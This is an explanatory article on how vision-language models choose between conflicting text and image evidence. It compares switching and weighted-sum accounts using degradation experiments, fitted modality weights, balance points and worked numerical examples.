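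A falling curve is a much weaker result than a law, which would also suggest that relative uncertainty determines the choice. Suppose a model follows the text in 80% of conflicts at a relative uncertainty of −1 and in 30% at 1. Someone who predicted text for every conflict in the first group and image for every conflict in the second would be wrong 20% and 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report how the rate of following the text changes with relative uncertainty, not how often relative uncertainty predicts the answer to a particular question.

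The curve's position is less stable than its direction. Zhang and colleagues found that the point where a model follows both sources equally often varied considerably between datasets. To predict whether a model that is somewhat surer of the text will follow it more than half the time, one also needs to know the model and the kind of question.

This may explain why *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that the favored source changes with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the makeup of the evidence, and that no single factor it examined reliably predicts which source a model will favor. Both findings can be true, because the text preference ratio can fall as relative uncertainty rises on every dataset while other influences raise or lower the ratio at every level of uncertainty.

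The shape of the curve also doesn't show how a model chooses. Barua and colleagues point out that a model that switches to the surer source and a model that blends evidence from both could produce the same smooth shift. For example, a ratio of 70% could come from a model that firmly chooses the text in seven conflicts out of ten, or from one that weighs both sources every time and slightly favors the text in seven of them.

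## Does the model switch to the surer source or blend the two?

A model that switches uses only the source it is surer of. A model that blends adds up the evidence from both, so a picture of pepper makes it less sure of "broccoli" even if "broccoli" remains its top answer. Barua and colleagues compared the two rules and found results that favor adding, but much of the gap they report arises because they fitted weights for only one of the rules.

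### Why a falling curve fits both rules

The text preference ratio counts answers, so it usually can't distinguish a model that switches to the surer source from one that adds the two sources' log-odds, because both give the same answer. Suppose the question alone favors neither answer, and the log-odds of the text answer, "broccoli", against the picture answer are +3 with the passage alone and −2 with the picture alone. With both sources, the log-odds are +3 for the model that switches and +1 for the model that adds. Both answer "broccoli", the first with a probability of 95% and the second with 73%.

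If both sources count equally and the question alone favors neither answer, a model that adds the evidence from text and image will always give the same answer as a model that switches to the surer source. This is because the sum of a positive and a negative number has the sign of the one with the larger absolute value.

The gradual slope Zhang and colleagues found doesn't rule out switching either. A switching model's curve would drop suddenly at zero only if its choice depended on exactly the entropies the researchers measured, and entropy measures certainty imperfectly. Suppose that, among the conflicts with a relative uncertainty of −0.5, the model is actually surer of the passage in seven out of ten. A switching model would then have a text preference ratio of 70% at that point, and the curve would slope.

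Averaging over pictures has a similar effect. A slight blur may make an invoice number unreadable but leave a pizza easy to recognize. The average preference then shifts gradually as the blur increases, even if the model switches abruptly from one source to the other on every picture.

To separate the rules, researchers have to look at how strongly the model prefers an answer, as well as which answer it prefers.

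### Blurring the image and scrambling the passage

Psychologists have long studied the same problem in people, as cue combination. In a classic experiment, people judged the height of a ridge that they could both see and hold between finger and thumb, while the apparatus made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. Their judgments were close to the seen height when the view was clear, and moved gradually towards the felt height as the view became noisier. The weight of each sense was close to the statistical optimum, which is inversely proportional to the variance of that sense's estimates. If touch has four times the variance of sight, sight should get a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, compared blending with a winner-take-all rule for people judging the size of a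 disk by touch, and also found near-optimal blending.

Answers such as "pepper" and "broccoli" have no midpoint, so a model can't average them as people average heights. But it can combine the evidence for each answer, and a blurred picture should then count for less because it provides weaker evidence.

Barua and colleagues borrowed the method of making each source less reliable in turn. They used 2,765 conflicts between an image and a text passage, of which 1,000 involved document images (DocVQA), 1,000 everyday photographs (VQAv2) and 765 real-world scenes (RealworldQA). In one, a scanned invoice has the number 100001, but the passage gives it as 52479. Most of the passages come from Deng and colleagues, but for the real-world scenes, Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the questions as open questions and invented a short passage for each that supports a different answer.

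The researchers made six versions of every image, from the original to one with a blur radius of 32 pixels. They also made six versions of every passage, replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its words with random words from the same dataset's passages. Words replaced at one level stay replaced at every higher level. Pairing each version of the image with each version of the passage gives 36 versions of each conflict, or nearly 100,000 in total. The document scans had about 15 times as many pixels as the photographs, so the same blur radius would have damaged them much less. The researchers therefore resized all images to about the same number of pixels before blurring them.

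They then measured the log-odds of four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) for every version. Blurring the image moved the average preference towards the text answer, and replacing words in the passage moved it towards the image answer. This is causal evidence, unlike Deng and colleagues' grid, because the question, the two candidate answers and the other source stayed the same.

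How quickly blur shifted the preference depended on the kind of image. On documents, a blur radius of 2 pixels was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image to the text, but the shift was more gradual on photographs and real-world scenes. Barua and colleagues think this is because documents depend on fine details, so even a slight blur can make a very informative scan nearly useless.

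Ghosh and colleagues found that preference shifted in the same direction in six other open models. They degraded images with blur and pixel noise, and text by deleting or replacing characters. For every model, on two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of charts, the median preference moved towards the source they had left clean, but the size of the shift varied widely. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the heaviest image degradation moved the median log-odds by only 0.006 on the larger arithmetic set, but by 1.98 on the charts.

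### From Bayes' rule to a weighted sum

Barua and colleagues derive the adding rule from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Write *t* for the passage, *v* for the image, *a*_T for the text answer and *a*_V for the image answer. All the probabilities below also depend on the question, which the formulas leave out for brevity. For the odds between two answers, Bayes' rule is

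$$\log\frac{P(a_T \mid t,v)}{P(a_V \mid t,v)} = \log\frac{P(t,v \mid a_T)}{P(t,v \mid a_V)} + \log\frac{P(a_T)}{P(a_V)}$$

The left side, *s*_J, is the joint log-odds. The middle term compares how likely this passage and image would be if the text answer were true with how likely they would be if the image answer were true. The last term, π₀, is the prior, the model's log-odds when it has only the question.

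The next step is to assume that the passage and the image are independent once the answer is known. If the vegetable is broccoli, for example, the wording of the passage should give no further information about what the picture looks like. The probability of the passage and image together is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$s_J = \log\frac{P(t \mid a_T)}{P(t \mid a_V)} + \log\frac{P(v \mid a_T)}{P(v \mid a_V)} + \pi_0$$

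The assumption can be wrong. If someone wrote the passage while looking at the same blurry picture, both sources may contain the same mistake, and adding them would count that mistake twice.

Another difficulty is that these models assign probabilities to words, so researchers cannot directly read off how likely a picture is given an answer. But Bayes' rule also applies to a model that has only one source. The text-only log-odds *s*_T are the sum of the passage's term and the prior, so subtracting the prior leaves the passage's term. This is the evidence strength *e*_T = *s*_T − π₀, and the image's evidence strength is *e*_V = *s*_V − π₀. Substituting both gives

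$$s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0 = s_T + s_V - \pi_0$$

Both single-source runs already include the model's prior, which is its guess from the question alone. Adding the two runs would count the prior twice, and subtracting it once corrects this.

So far, each source moves the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone. Studies of people had found systematic biases towards one sense, so Barua and colleagues allow for something similar by giving each source a modality weight:

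$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

A weight of 0.5 means the source has half as much effect in combination as alone. The researchers fit one pair of weights for each model and dataset, so differences in certainty between conflicts change the evidence strengths but not the weights.

Suppose the log-odds are +4 with the passage, −3 with the picture and +0.5 with only the question. The passage then has an evidence strength of 3.5 and the picture −3.5. The table shows the probability of "broccoli", assuming the model answers either "broccoli" or "pepper".

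| Rule | Joint log-odds | Probability of "broccoli" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the surer source | 4 | 98% |
| Add without weights | 3.5 − 3.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Add with weights of 0.6 (text) and 0.9 (image) | 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.5 = −0.55 | 37% |

With the weights in the last row, the model would probably answer "pepper", even though it is more confident in "broccoli" from the passage than in "pepper" from the picture.

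### Which rule predicts better?

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights using only the 11 of 36 versions in which at most one source was degraded. They then used the weights to predict the joint log-odds in the other 25 versions, where both sources were degraded, for conflicts not used in the fitting. The fitting never included a blurred image together with a scrambled passage, so a rule can predict these versions well only if it describes how the two sources combine.

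They scored each rule by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Model | Switch to the surer source | Add without weights | Add with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 |

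The weighted sum scores 0.69 to 0.86, and the switching rule scores 0.22 to 0.35 lower. In three larger models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the weighted sum scores 0.76 to 0.87, and the switching rule scores 0.26 to 0.55 lower.

Barua and colleagues conclude that the models blend the sources. But the weighted sum has two fitted numbers and the switching rule has none, so it is fairer to compare switching with the unweighted sum, which also has none. The unweighted sum beats switching by only 0.03 to 0.11, and on the real-world scenes it does slightly worse than switching for three of the four models. Most of the weighted sum's lead therefore comes from its weights. The researchers did not test a switching rule with weights, such as one that multiplies the surer source's log-odds by 0.7.

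Still, such a rule would probably not do as well as the weighted sum. Barua and colleagues also trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees and could learn an approximate switching rule with almost any weights. Both methods had the same inputs and could learn from all 36 versions. The random forest's R² was lower than the weighted sum's for two of the four models and at most 0.015 higher for the other two. If the models were switching, the random forest should have had a clear advantage.

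The unweighted sum also does better against switching when the test includes all 36 versions, with a lead of roughly 0.09 to 0.20. This makes sense if the models add, because the two rules' predictions differ most when both sources are clear and strongly support opposite answers. The main test leaves out those cases.

Barua and colleagues also tested the assumption that the text and image act independently. A model might interpret a vague green shape differently after reading about broccoli, so the effect of the picture could depend on the passage. To allow for this, they added a term that multiplies the two evidence strengths, but it raised R² by at most 0.001. The small gain is surprising because these models can mix information from text and image at every layer, and their design doesn't require the result to be a simple sum.

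Fitting a separate weight for the prior (the model's guess from the question) and adding a constant raised R² by at most 0.017. The prior's fitted weight was close to 1 for three models, as Bayes' rule requires. For Qwen3.5-4B it was only 0.53 to 0.66, so that model relied less on its prior than the rule requires.

The fit is worse for Gemma3-4B than for the other models, with an R² of 0.61 on real-world scenes and 0.65 on photographs. This may be partly because its question-only run used a different prefix. Its question-only log-odds varied more from conflict to conflict than those of the other models, and an error in them also affects both evidence strengths.

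R² measures how well a rule predicts log-odds, not how often it predicts the right answer. A rule that predicts −0.3 when the true log-odds are +0.3 gets the answer wrong despite a small error, while one that predicts +4 when they are +8 gets it right despite a large error. On average over many conflicts, the weighted sum predicted quite accurately how much blur or word replacement flips a model's preference.

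The weighted sum also can't predict a joint answer that matches neither source, because the researchers scored only two candidates. When random words replace the whole passage and the picture is too blurred to recognize, both evidence strengths should be close to zero, so the formula relies mostly on the prior. It still gives odds between "broccoli" and "pepper", although the model may well answer "lettuce".

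### Do the weights hold for other kinds of damage?

If the weights describe how a model combines text and image, they should stay the same when something other than blur makes the image hard to read. Barua and colleagues tested this by blacking out a growing share of the image's pixels and by weakening the passages without making them ungrammatical.

One question asks which brand of skis a man is using. The picture supports Fischer, but in the original passage the name Rossignol is clearly visible on the side. Five weaker versions of the passage gradually remove the support for Rossignol. In the first, the name is faintly visible. In the second, there is only partial lettering that looks like the start of the name, and in the third, the skier has gear from a traditional French brand. The last version describes him speeding between red gates and contains nothing about the brand.

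The researchers measured the evidence strengths again for these new versions, but kept the weights they had fitted to blurred images and scrambled passages. The R² was within 0.021 of what they got by fitting new weights. For three of the four models, the old weights did slightly better.

This result also bears on the worry that Zhang and colleagues' harder passages were less explicit too. Weakening the ski passages makes them less explicit, while scrambling mostly damages a passage in other ways. If models gave plain assertions extra weight, beyond the certainty those assertions produce, the weights from scrambled passages should have worked poorly for the weakened ones. They worked well, so explicitness probably matters mainly through the text-only log-odds. The models could still be copying, however. A model that tends to repeat "Rossignol" from its prompt would also do so when given the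 passage alone, and the researchers would count this as evidence from the text.

However, the weights differ between datasets, so predicting a model's choices on a new kind of question would require fitting them again on conflicts involving such questions.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) independently tested the same formula on four other models, using 2,000 questions about photographs and a blank grey image for the runs without a picture. The fitted weights were all below 1, ranging from 0.59 to 0.90 for the image and from 0.61 to 0.78 for the text. Random errors in the measured log-odds can make weights look too small, so Basavaraj and Chandel asked each question with the answer options in both orders, estimated the error from the differences and corrected for it. Barua and colleagues' weights for individual conflicts were also all below 1. So in both studies,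 a source moved the log-odds less when the model also had the other source.

A model that switches between sources without blending them could also produce weights below 1. If it used only the passage in 60% of conflicts and only the picture in the other 40%, a fitted sum could give the text a weight of about 0.6 and the image about 0.4. Basavaraj and Chandel did not test a switching rule, so their results fit a weighted sum but don't rule out switching.

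### When the answer is a number

When the answer is a number, a model can blend the two sources. If a passage puts a marker at 0.40 on a line and a picture shows it at 0.50, the model can answer 0.45.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) asked nine models to estimate positions, line-length ratios and maze distances from text, images or both. The text and image described the same thing, so any disagreement between them came from the model's own errors. Many models gave a blurred image less weight when comparing line lengths. GPT-5 Mini estimated maze distances almost perfectly from the text and much less accurately from the image. When it had both, the image still influenced its estimates more than it should have, so the model had not simply switched to the more reliable source.

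A simple weighted average doesn't describe Llama-4 Maverick's estimates as well. When the model had both sources, its estimates were more accurate than an average weighted by each source's reliability, and a random forest fitted them better than a weighted average did. The better fit alone would be weak evidence, because a random forest can fit almost anything. Together with the higher accuracy, it suggests that the model combined the sources in a more complicated way than averaging.

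Other evidence looks like switching. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. The picture showed the marker as a blob with varying blur, and a sentence gave its position as an exact value or a range. The two positions differed by 0.05 or 0.10, and the prompt told the models to combine them. For all six models, the average weight given to the picture was higher when the picture was more reliable relative to the sentence, as expected from blending. But between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 for the picture often meant that a model copied the text most of the time and read the picture the rest of the time.

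A model that copies a number from one source may still be combining evidence from both, though. It writes a number as a sequence of tokens, and 0.45 doesn't become probable just because 0.40 and 0.50 both are. Suppose the sentence gives 0.40, the picture shows 0.50, and the model combines them into a 50% probability for 0.40, 40% for 0.50 and very little for anything in between. If it gives the most probable answer, it will copy the sentence exactly, even though a slightly sharper picture would have changed its answer to 0.50.

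## Why does the surer source sometimes lose?

A model that generally favours images can follow an image even when it is somewhat surer of the text. Zhang et al. and Barua et al. both try to separate this general preference from the model's certainty in a particular conflict. They measure the preference differently, and for one family of models they seem to disagree about whether it favours images or text.

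### The balance point

The text preference ratio falls as a model becomes less sure of the text relative to the image. Zhang and colleagues define the balance point as the relative uncertainty at which the ratio crosses 50%. A model with no preference for either source should have a balance point of zero, where it is equally sure of both.

A negative balance point indicates a preference for images, because the model follows text and image equally often only when it is surer of the text. At a balance point of −0.5, the text-only entropy is 60% of the image-only entropy, and at −1 it is a third. A positive balance point indicates a preference for text.

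Suppose a model's balance point is −1, and its entropy is 0.2 for the passage about broccoli and 0.4 for the picture of the pepper. The relative uncertainty is −0.67, so the model is surer of "broccoli". But −0.67 is above the balance point, so the model will answer "pepper" in more than half of such conflicts. The same is true for any relative uncertainty between −1 and zero. Below −1, the model still follows the picture some of the time, because the curve slopes gradually.

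The Qwen-VL models had clearly negative balance points, while the LLaVA models' were near or above zero. Zhang and colleagues use this difference to explain why the two families made such different choices on a similar mix of conflicts.

The overall share of image answers can rank two models the wrong way round. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than the newer Qwen2.5-VL, yet Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point and so the stronger preference for images. The reason is that Qwen2-VL was surer of the image in more of its conflicts. Some invented figures show how this can happen, with model A in the role of Qwen2-VL:

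| | Conflicts where it is surer of the text | Follows the image when surer of the text | Follows the image when surer of the image | Follows the image overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 95% | 75% |

Model B follows the image more often than model A in both kinds of conflict, but less often overall.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2-VL's stronger visual abilities on this dataset. This explanation can work even though they also found that Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest entropy of the models they measured, because Qwen2-VL doesn't have to be better at reading the pictures. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL has entropies of 0.02 for the text and 0.1 for the image, and Qwen2-VL has 0.6 and 0.3. Qwen2.5-VL is then surer of both sources, but only Qwen2-VL is surer of the image than of the text.

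Zhang and colleagues call this preference inherent and stable, and *Beyond Fixed Biases* also describes it as stable. But their balance points vary considerably between datasets. They attribute the shifts to differences in the datasets' texts and pictures, which change the entropies, and to a model's preference for a specific type of data. This weakens the original claim, because the balance point was supposed to measure preference separately from how sure a model is on a dataset. If the preference depends on the type of data, researchers can't assume that a preference measured on colored triangles also holds for invoices.

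### Evidence strength and modality weight

Barua and colleagues fitted a weighted sum in which each source contributes its evidence strength multiplied by a modality weight. The standing preference is the text weight divided by the image weight, so a ratio below 1 means that the model gives images more weight. They also divided the average strength of the text evidence by that of the image evidence, using undamaged passages and pictures. The last column below is the product of the two unrounded ratios, so a value above 1 means that the text contributes more on average.

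| Model | Dataset | Evidence ratio (text/image) | Weight ratio (text/image) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Documents | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| | Photographs | 1.40 | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| | Real-world scenes | 2.66 | 1.44 | 3.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| | Photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| | Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |
| Gemma3-4B | Documents | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
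| | Photographs | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.47 |
| | Real-world scenes | 3.77 | 1.27 | 4.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Documents | 1.86 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| | Photographs | 2.83 | 0.62 | 1.75 |
| | Real-world scenes | 3.07 | 0.56 | 1.72 |

The text evidence is stronger in every row, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. Barua and colleagues expected this, because the passage states the answer while the model has to work it out from the image. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash give images more weight on all three datasets, but in five of their six rows this isn't enough to cancel the text's advantage, so they still mostly follow the text.

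Qwen3.5-4B leans toward the image on documents and toward the text on real-world scenes, even though its weight ratio is almost the same on both (0.661 and 0.675). At these ratios, the text evidence has to be about 1.5 times as strong as the image evidence to contribute equally. On documents it is 1.44 times as strong, so the image contributes slightly more (1.44 × 0.661 = 0.95). On real-world scenes it is 2.88 times as strong, so the text contributes almost twice as much as the image (2.88 × 0.675 = 1.94).

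Most of that change comes from the pictures. After weighting, the average passage moves Qwen3.5-4B's log-odds by nearly the same amount on documents (2.36) and real-world scenes (2.27). The average picture moves them by 2.48 on documents but only 1.17 on real-world scenes.

The evidence ratios partly reflect how the researchers prepared and averaged the data. They had shrunk the document scans, so even the undamaged ones were probably harder to read than a user's upload. They also averaged the evidence with its sign, so effects in opposite directions partly cancelled. If eight pictures move the log-odds by 3 towards the image answer and two misread pictures move them by 3 towards the text answer, the average is 1.8, even though each picture had a strong effect. Given the image alone, Qwen3.5-4B favored the intended answer on 90% of documents and 80% of real-world scenes, so misread or ambiguous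 pictures probably explain some of the difference between the two.

Gemma3-4B leans towards text more than Qwen3.5-4B does, yet it weights the two sources about equally on documents and photographs. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported largely results from stronger text evidence. This is plausible, but they tested none of the ten models in Deng and colleagues' study. The LLaVA models in particular may also have a real preference for text, since some of the balance points that Zhang and colleagues found for them were above zero.

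### When the certainty comes from the question

The surer source can also lose when a model weights both sources equally. Suppose a passage describes a banana as yellow and the photograph shows a purple one. These are the log-odds of "yellow" against "purple":

- With the question only, they are +1.5, because the model expects bananas to be yellow.
- With the passage, they are +2, so the passage has added only 0.5.
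- With the photograph, they are −1.5, so the photograph has moved them by 3 towards "purple".

By the usual comparison, the model is surer of the text, with a probability of 88% for "yellow" from the passage against 82% for "purple" from the photograph. But adding the text evidence, the image evidence and the prior gives 0.5 − 3 + 1.5 = −1, and the model answers "purple". Most of its confidence in the text came from its prior preference for "yellow", which the sum counts only once.

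This could affect many conflicts. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real-world scenes, the log-odds given the question alone have a standard deviation of 1.8, while a picture moves the log-odds by only 1.2 on average.

### Fixed weights can move the balance point

The two measures of preference are related, but one can change while the other stays the same. For example, a model might give text two thirds of the weight it gives images. If only two answers are possible and the question favors neither, this model is evenly split whenever the text evidence is 1.5 times as strong as the image evidence.

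If the image evidence is 1 and the text evidence 1.5, the model gives its image answer a probability of 73% and its text answer 82%, and the relative uncertainty is −0.20. If the strengths are 4 and 6, the probabilities are 98.2% and 99.8%, and the relative uncertainty is −1.36. The model is evenly split in both cases, with the same weights, so its balance point is −0.20 when it is fairly unsure of each answer and −1.36 when it is very sure.

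Zhang and colleagues found a shift in this direction, with balance points closer to zero in the half of their cases with higher total entropy. The shifts were small, so the effect may be weaker in practice than in this simple calculation. Still, a difference in balance point between two datasets doesn't prove that the model's preference differs, because the model may just be surer of its answers on one of them.

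Modality weights seem more stable, at least within a dataset. When Barua and colleagues refitted them on blacked-out images and weakened passages, the weight ratio changed by a median of 4.5% and always by less than 10%. But the weights change between datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B weights the two sources nearly equally on documents but gives text 45% more weight on photographs. So by this measure too, a model's preference depends partly on the kind of question.

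### Does Qwen2.5-VL prefer images?

Zhang and colleagues found a strong preference for images in Qwen2.5-VL, and the MC² results of Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest the same. But in the table above, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives text at least as much weight as images.

Size explains part of the difference. Barua and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter version, and its weight ratios were 0.97 on documents, 1.00 on photographs and 1.03 on real-world scenes. The larger Gemma3 model also leaned more towards images than the smaller one, with ratios of 0.80 to 0.90, but the larger Qwen3.5 had almost the same ratios as the smaller one. The Qwen2.5-VL model that strongly favored images in MC² had 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of their Qwen2.5-VL model. If it had 7 billion parameters, size would explain a shift from preferring text to having no preference, but not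 a strong preference for images.

The two studies also used different data. Zhang and colleagues used colored shapes and excluded misread pictures, while Barua and colleagues kept them. Random errors in measuring the image evidence would also make a model seem less influenced by images than it is.

A second set of fits gives this some support. Barua and colleagues averaged the log-odds over all conflicts at each level of damage, which evens out errors in individual conflicts, and fitted the weights to those averages. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weight ratio fell from 1.44 to 1.09 on real-world scenes and from 1.45 to 1.27 on photographs. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell from 1.03 to 0.88 on real-world scenes. All three changes are towards images, though the researchers caution that averaging doesn't by itself correct for measurement error.

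The choice of measure probably matters less here. It can exaggerate an existing preference, as in the calculation above, where a weight ratio of two thirds produced a balance point of −1.36. But a model with equal weights and no prior would have a balance point of zero however sure it was. Its balance point would be strongly negative only if something else raised the image-only entropy, for example if the model split its probability between "Yellow" and "yellow" mainly when answering from a picture.

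The two results are therefore compatible, though differences in model size and data may not explain the whole gap. Computing both measures for one version of Qwen2.5-VL on one set of conflicts would settle whether they do.

### Harder questions

The shift from text to image that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found on harder mathematics problems is similarly hard to interpret. They created the conflicts by changing one root of a polynomial or a few entries in a network's table of connections, and they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly when text and image agreed.

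In a third task, the model had to say whether a function was convex (curving upwards) or concave. Pezeshkpour and colleagues multiplied the formula's coefficients by −1 so that it contradicted the plot. The stronger models relied less on the formula as it got longer, while the results for the two Qwen2-VL models were mixed. The researchers suspect that a formula's length is a noisy measure of its difficulty, since the models made more errors on some of the shorter ones.

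Barua and colleagues point out that this shift towards images could occur because the text provides less evidence or because the model gives text less weight. Suppose a graph always provides evidence of 2 for its answer and both weights start at 1. With a linear formula that provides evidence of 4 for a different answer, the joint log-odds are 4 − 2 = +2, and the model follows the formula. With a cubic formula, they are −1, and it follows the graph. The cubic formula may have provided evidence of only 1 with the weights unchanged (1 − 2 = −1), or it may still have provided evidence of 4 while the text weight fell to 0.25 (0.25 × 4 − 2 = −1). The joint answers are the same in both cases, so only running the model on the formula alone can distinguish the two explanations.

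Some evidence suggests that models tend to follow the source they find easier to use. Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed models the conflicting pairs and asked which source would be easier to use. The stronger models mostly named the source they had followed. Where the models' answers predicted their choices poorly, the models had mostly based those answers on the general description of the task rather than the particular question. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, a summary from the company where the researchers work, adds that models that did poorly with text alone tended to favor images, and vice versa. But a model's statement about which source is easier does not measure its certainty.

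GPT-4o's results also show the limits of this explanation. The table compares its accuracy when given only the image or only the altered text with its lean when the two conflict. The lean is the percentage of image answers minus the percentage of text answers.

| Task | Correct from text alone | Correct from image alone | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial roots | 34.3% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
| Network connections | 84.3% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
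| Convexity | 90.2% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| Science questions | 89.8% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Positions of objects in photographs | 95.9% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

The first two rows fit the idea that a model follows the source it handles better. But on convexity, GPT-4o was about equally accurate with text and images, and it strongly favored the text. On the positions of objects, it was far more accurate with text, yet it leaned slightly towards the image. Other models leaned much further towards text on that task. The largest lean towards text on any task was 85.1 points in the published version of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study, up from 74.4 in the preprint.

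The weights GPT-4o gives to text and image may differ between these tasks, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B's do between documents and photographs. Accuracy is also only a rough measure of certainty. Barua and colleagues suggest measuring how strong the text and image evidence is at each level of difficulty. If the text evidence weakens as formulas get longer and the same weights still predict the joint answers, we would not need to assume that the model's preference changes.

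## What happens when the model is unsure of both?

When a model is unsure of both its image answer and its text answer, it often gives neither. Deng and colleagues found this in cases where both certainties were in the lowest third. For example, a model that is unsure whether a dark photograph shows pepper, and equally unsure whether a muddled passage is about broccoli, may well answer "spinach" when given both.

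The paper reports this result in one sentence of its text and one sentence of a caption, neither of which gives a percentage. It doesn't discuss why the result occurs. Random sampling can't be the reason, because the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable token.

At least four things could produce such answers:

- Both sources leave room for the same third answer, and it comes out on top when the model combines them.
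- Several answers are nearly tied, and almost any change to the prompt can change which one wins.
- The joint answer means the same as the image answer or the text answer, but the wording is different.
- The model declines to answer, for example by writing "I don't know".

More than one of these may be at work.

### A third answer that fits both sources

Suppose a model has to name the color of a triangle, and both the picture and the passage are hard to make out. The table gives invented probabilities for this case and for one where both sources are clear. The probabilities for each source don't add up to 1 because other colors get the rest.

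| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsure of both** | | | |
| Image only | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Text only | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Combined (share among the three) | 12% | 75% | 12% |
| **Sure of both** | | | |
| Image only | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Text only | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Combined (share among the three) | 44% | 12% | 44% |

In both cases the image answer is "red" and the text answer is "blue". If the two sources are independent and the question alone favors no color, Bayes' rule combines the sources by multiplying each color's two probabilities. In the unsure case, red gets 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, blue gets the same, and orange gets 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225. Orange therefore has 75% of the total for the three colors (0.1225 / 0.1625). In the clear case, orange gets 0.0025, while red and blue get 0.009 each.

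Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is the unweighted sum that Barua and colleagues tested, with three answers instead of two. Modality weights below 1, like the ones they fitted, don't change the top answer here. With a weight of 0.7 for both sources, orange still gets 64% in the unsure case.

A third answer can win even when the model is sure of both sources. Suppose the image gives red 0.90, orange 0.099 and blue 0.001, and the text gives the same figures with red and blue exchanged. The model is 90% sure of each answer, yet orange ends up with 84%, because each source gives the other's answer a probability of only 0.001. This depends on the two sources sharing a second choice that neither rules out. Low certainty makes this more likely because it leaves more probability for second choices.

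A shared second choice may also come from the question, since a model that can't make out either source may fall back on its usual guess in both runs. Bayes' rule counts that guess only once, by dividing by the question-only probabilities. If the model gives orange 0.8 from the question alone, and red and blue 0.1 each, orange's share in the unsure case falls from 75% to 28%. Both sources have made orange less likely than it was from the question alone, but a model that doesn't correct for its prior would still answer "orange".

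### The McGurk effect

People also sometimes perceive something that neither source supplied. *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (2026) describes the McGurk effect, in which people who hear "ba" while watching a face say "ga" often perceive a different syllable, typically "da" (*Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings*, 2017).

The psychologist Dominic Massaro explained such effects by proposing that hearing and sight each give every syllable some degree of support, and that the listener multiplies the two. In his account, the probability of perceiving a syllable is its product divided by the sum of the products for all the syllables. "Da" sounds somewhat like "ba" and looks much like "ga" on the lips, since the lips don't close for "da" or "ga". It can therefore have the largest product without being the best match for the sound or the lips. Barua and colleagues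 cite Massaro's work to support their own treatment of choices between separate answers.

The McGurk effect can occur even when people are sure of one sense. Suppose the sound alone is clear, giving "ba" 90%, "da" 9% and "ga" 1%, while the lips alone give "ga" 50%, "da" 45% and "ba" 0.1%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each syllable gives "da" 87% of the total. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the effect is a better parallel for cases where both sources share a second choice than for cases where both are uncertain.

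Artificial networks can show a similar shift. In the 2017 study, mismatched lip movements made one version of the network worse at telling a recorded "b" from a "d". It was right 93.0% of the time when the sound came with the lip movements of a "b" and 92.7% with those of a "p", which look the same, but only 79.6% with those of a "g".

*Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect* (2024) found fusion in larger networks that had not been trained to produce it. Unlike Massaro's account, it proposes that the networks merge sound and lip movements into one wrong representation before any comparison of syllables, then classify that representation correctly. A voice and a moving mouth are recordings of the same event, closely matched in time, unlike a photograph of pepper and a sentence about broccoli. The McGurk effect therefore shows that combining two sources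 can produce a third answer, but it is weak evidence that vision-language models do so when they are unsure.

### Near-ties

A joint answer can also match neither source even when the model has not combined information from the two. Suppose a model that sees only the picture assigns probabilities of 0.22 to "pepper", 0.21 to "spinach" and 0.20 to "basil". It answers "pepper", but a shift of two percentage points would change the answer. Adding a passage to the prompt may shift the probabilities that much, whatever the passage is about.

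This would produce many answers that match neither source. If five vegetables were almost equally likely and small changes in the prompt determined at random which one the model chose, the joint answer would differ from both the image answer and the text answer three times out of five.

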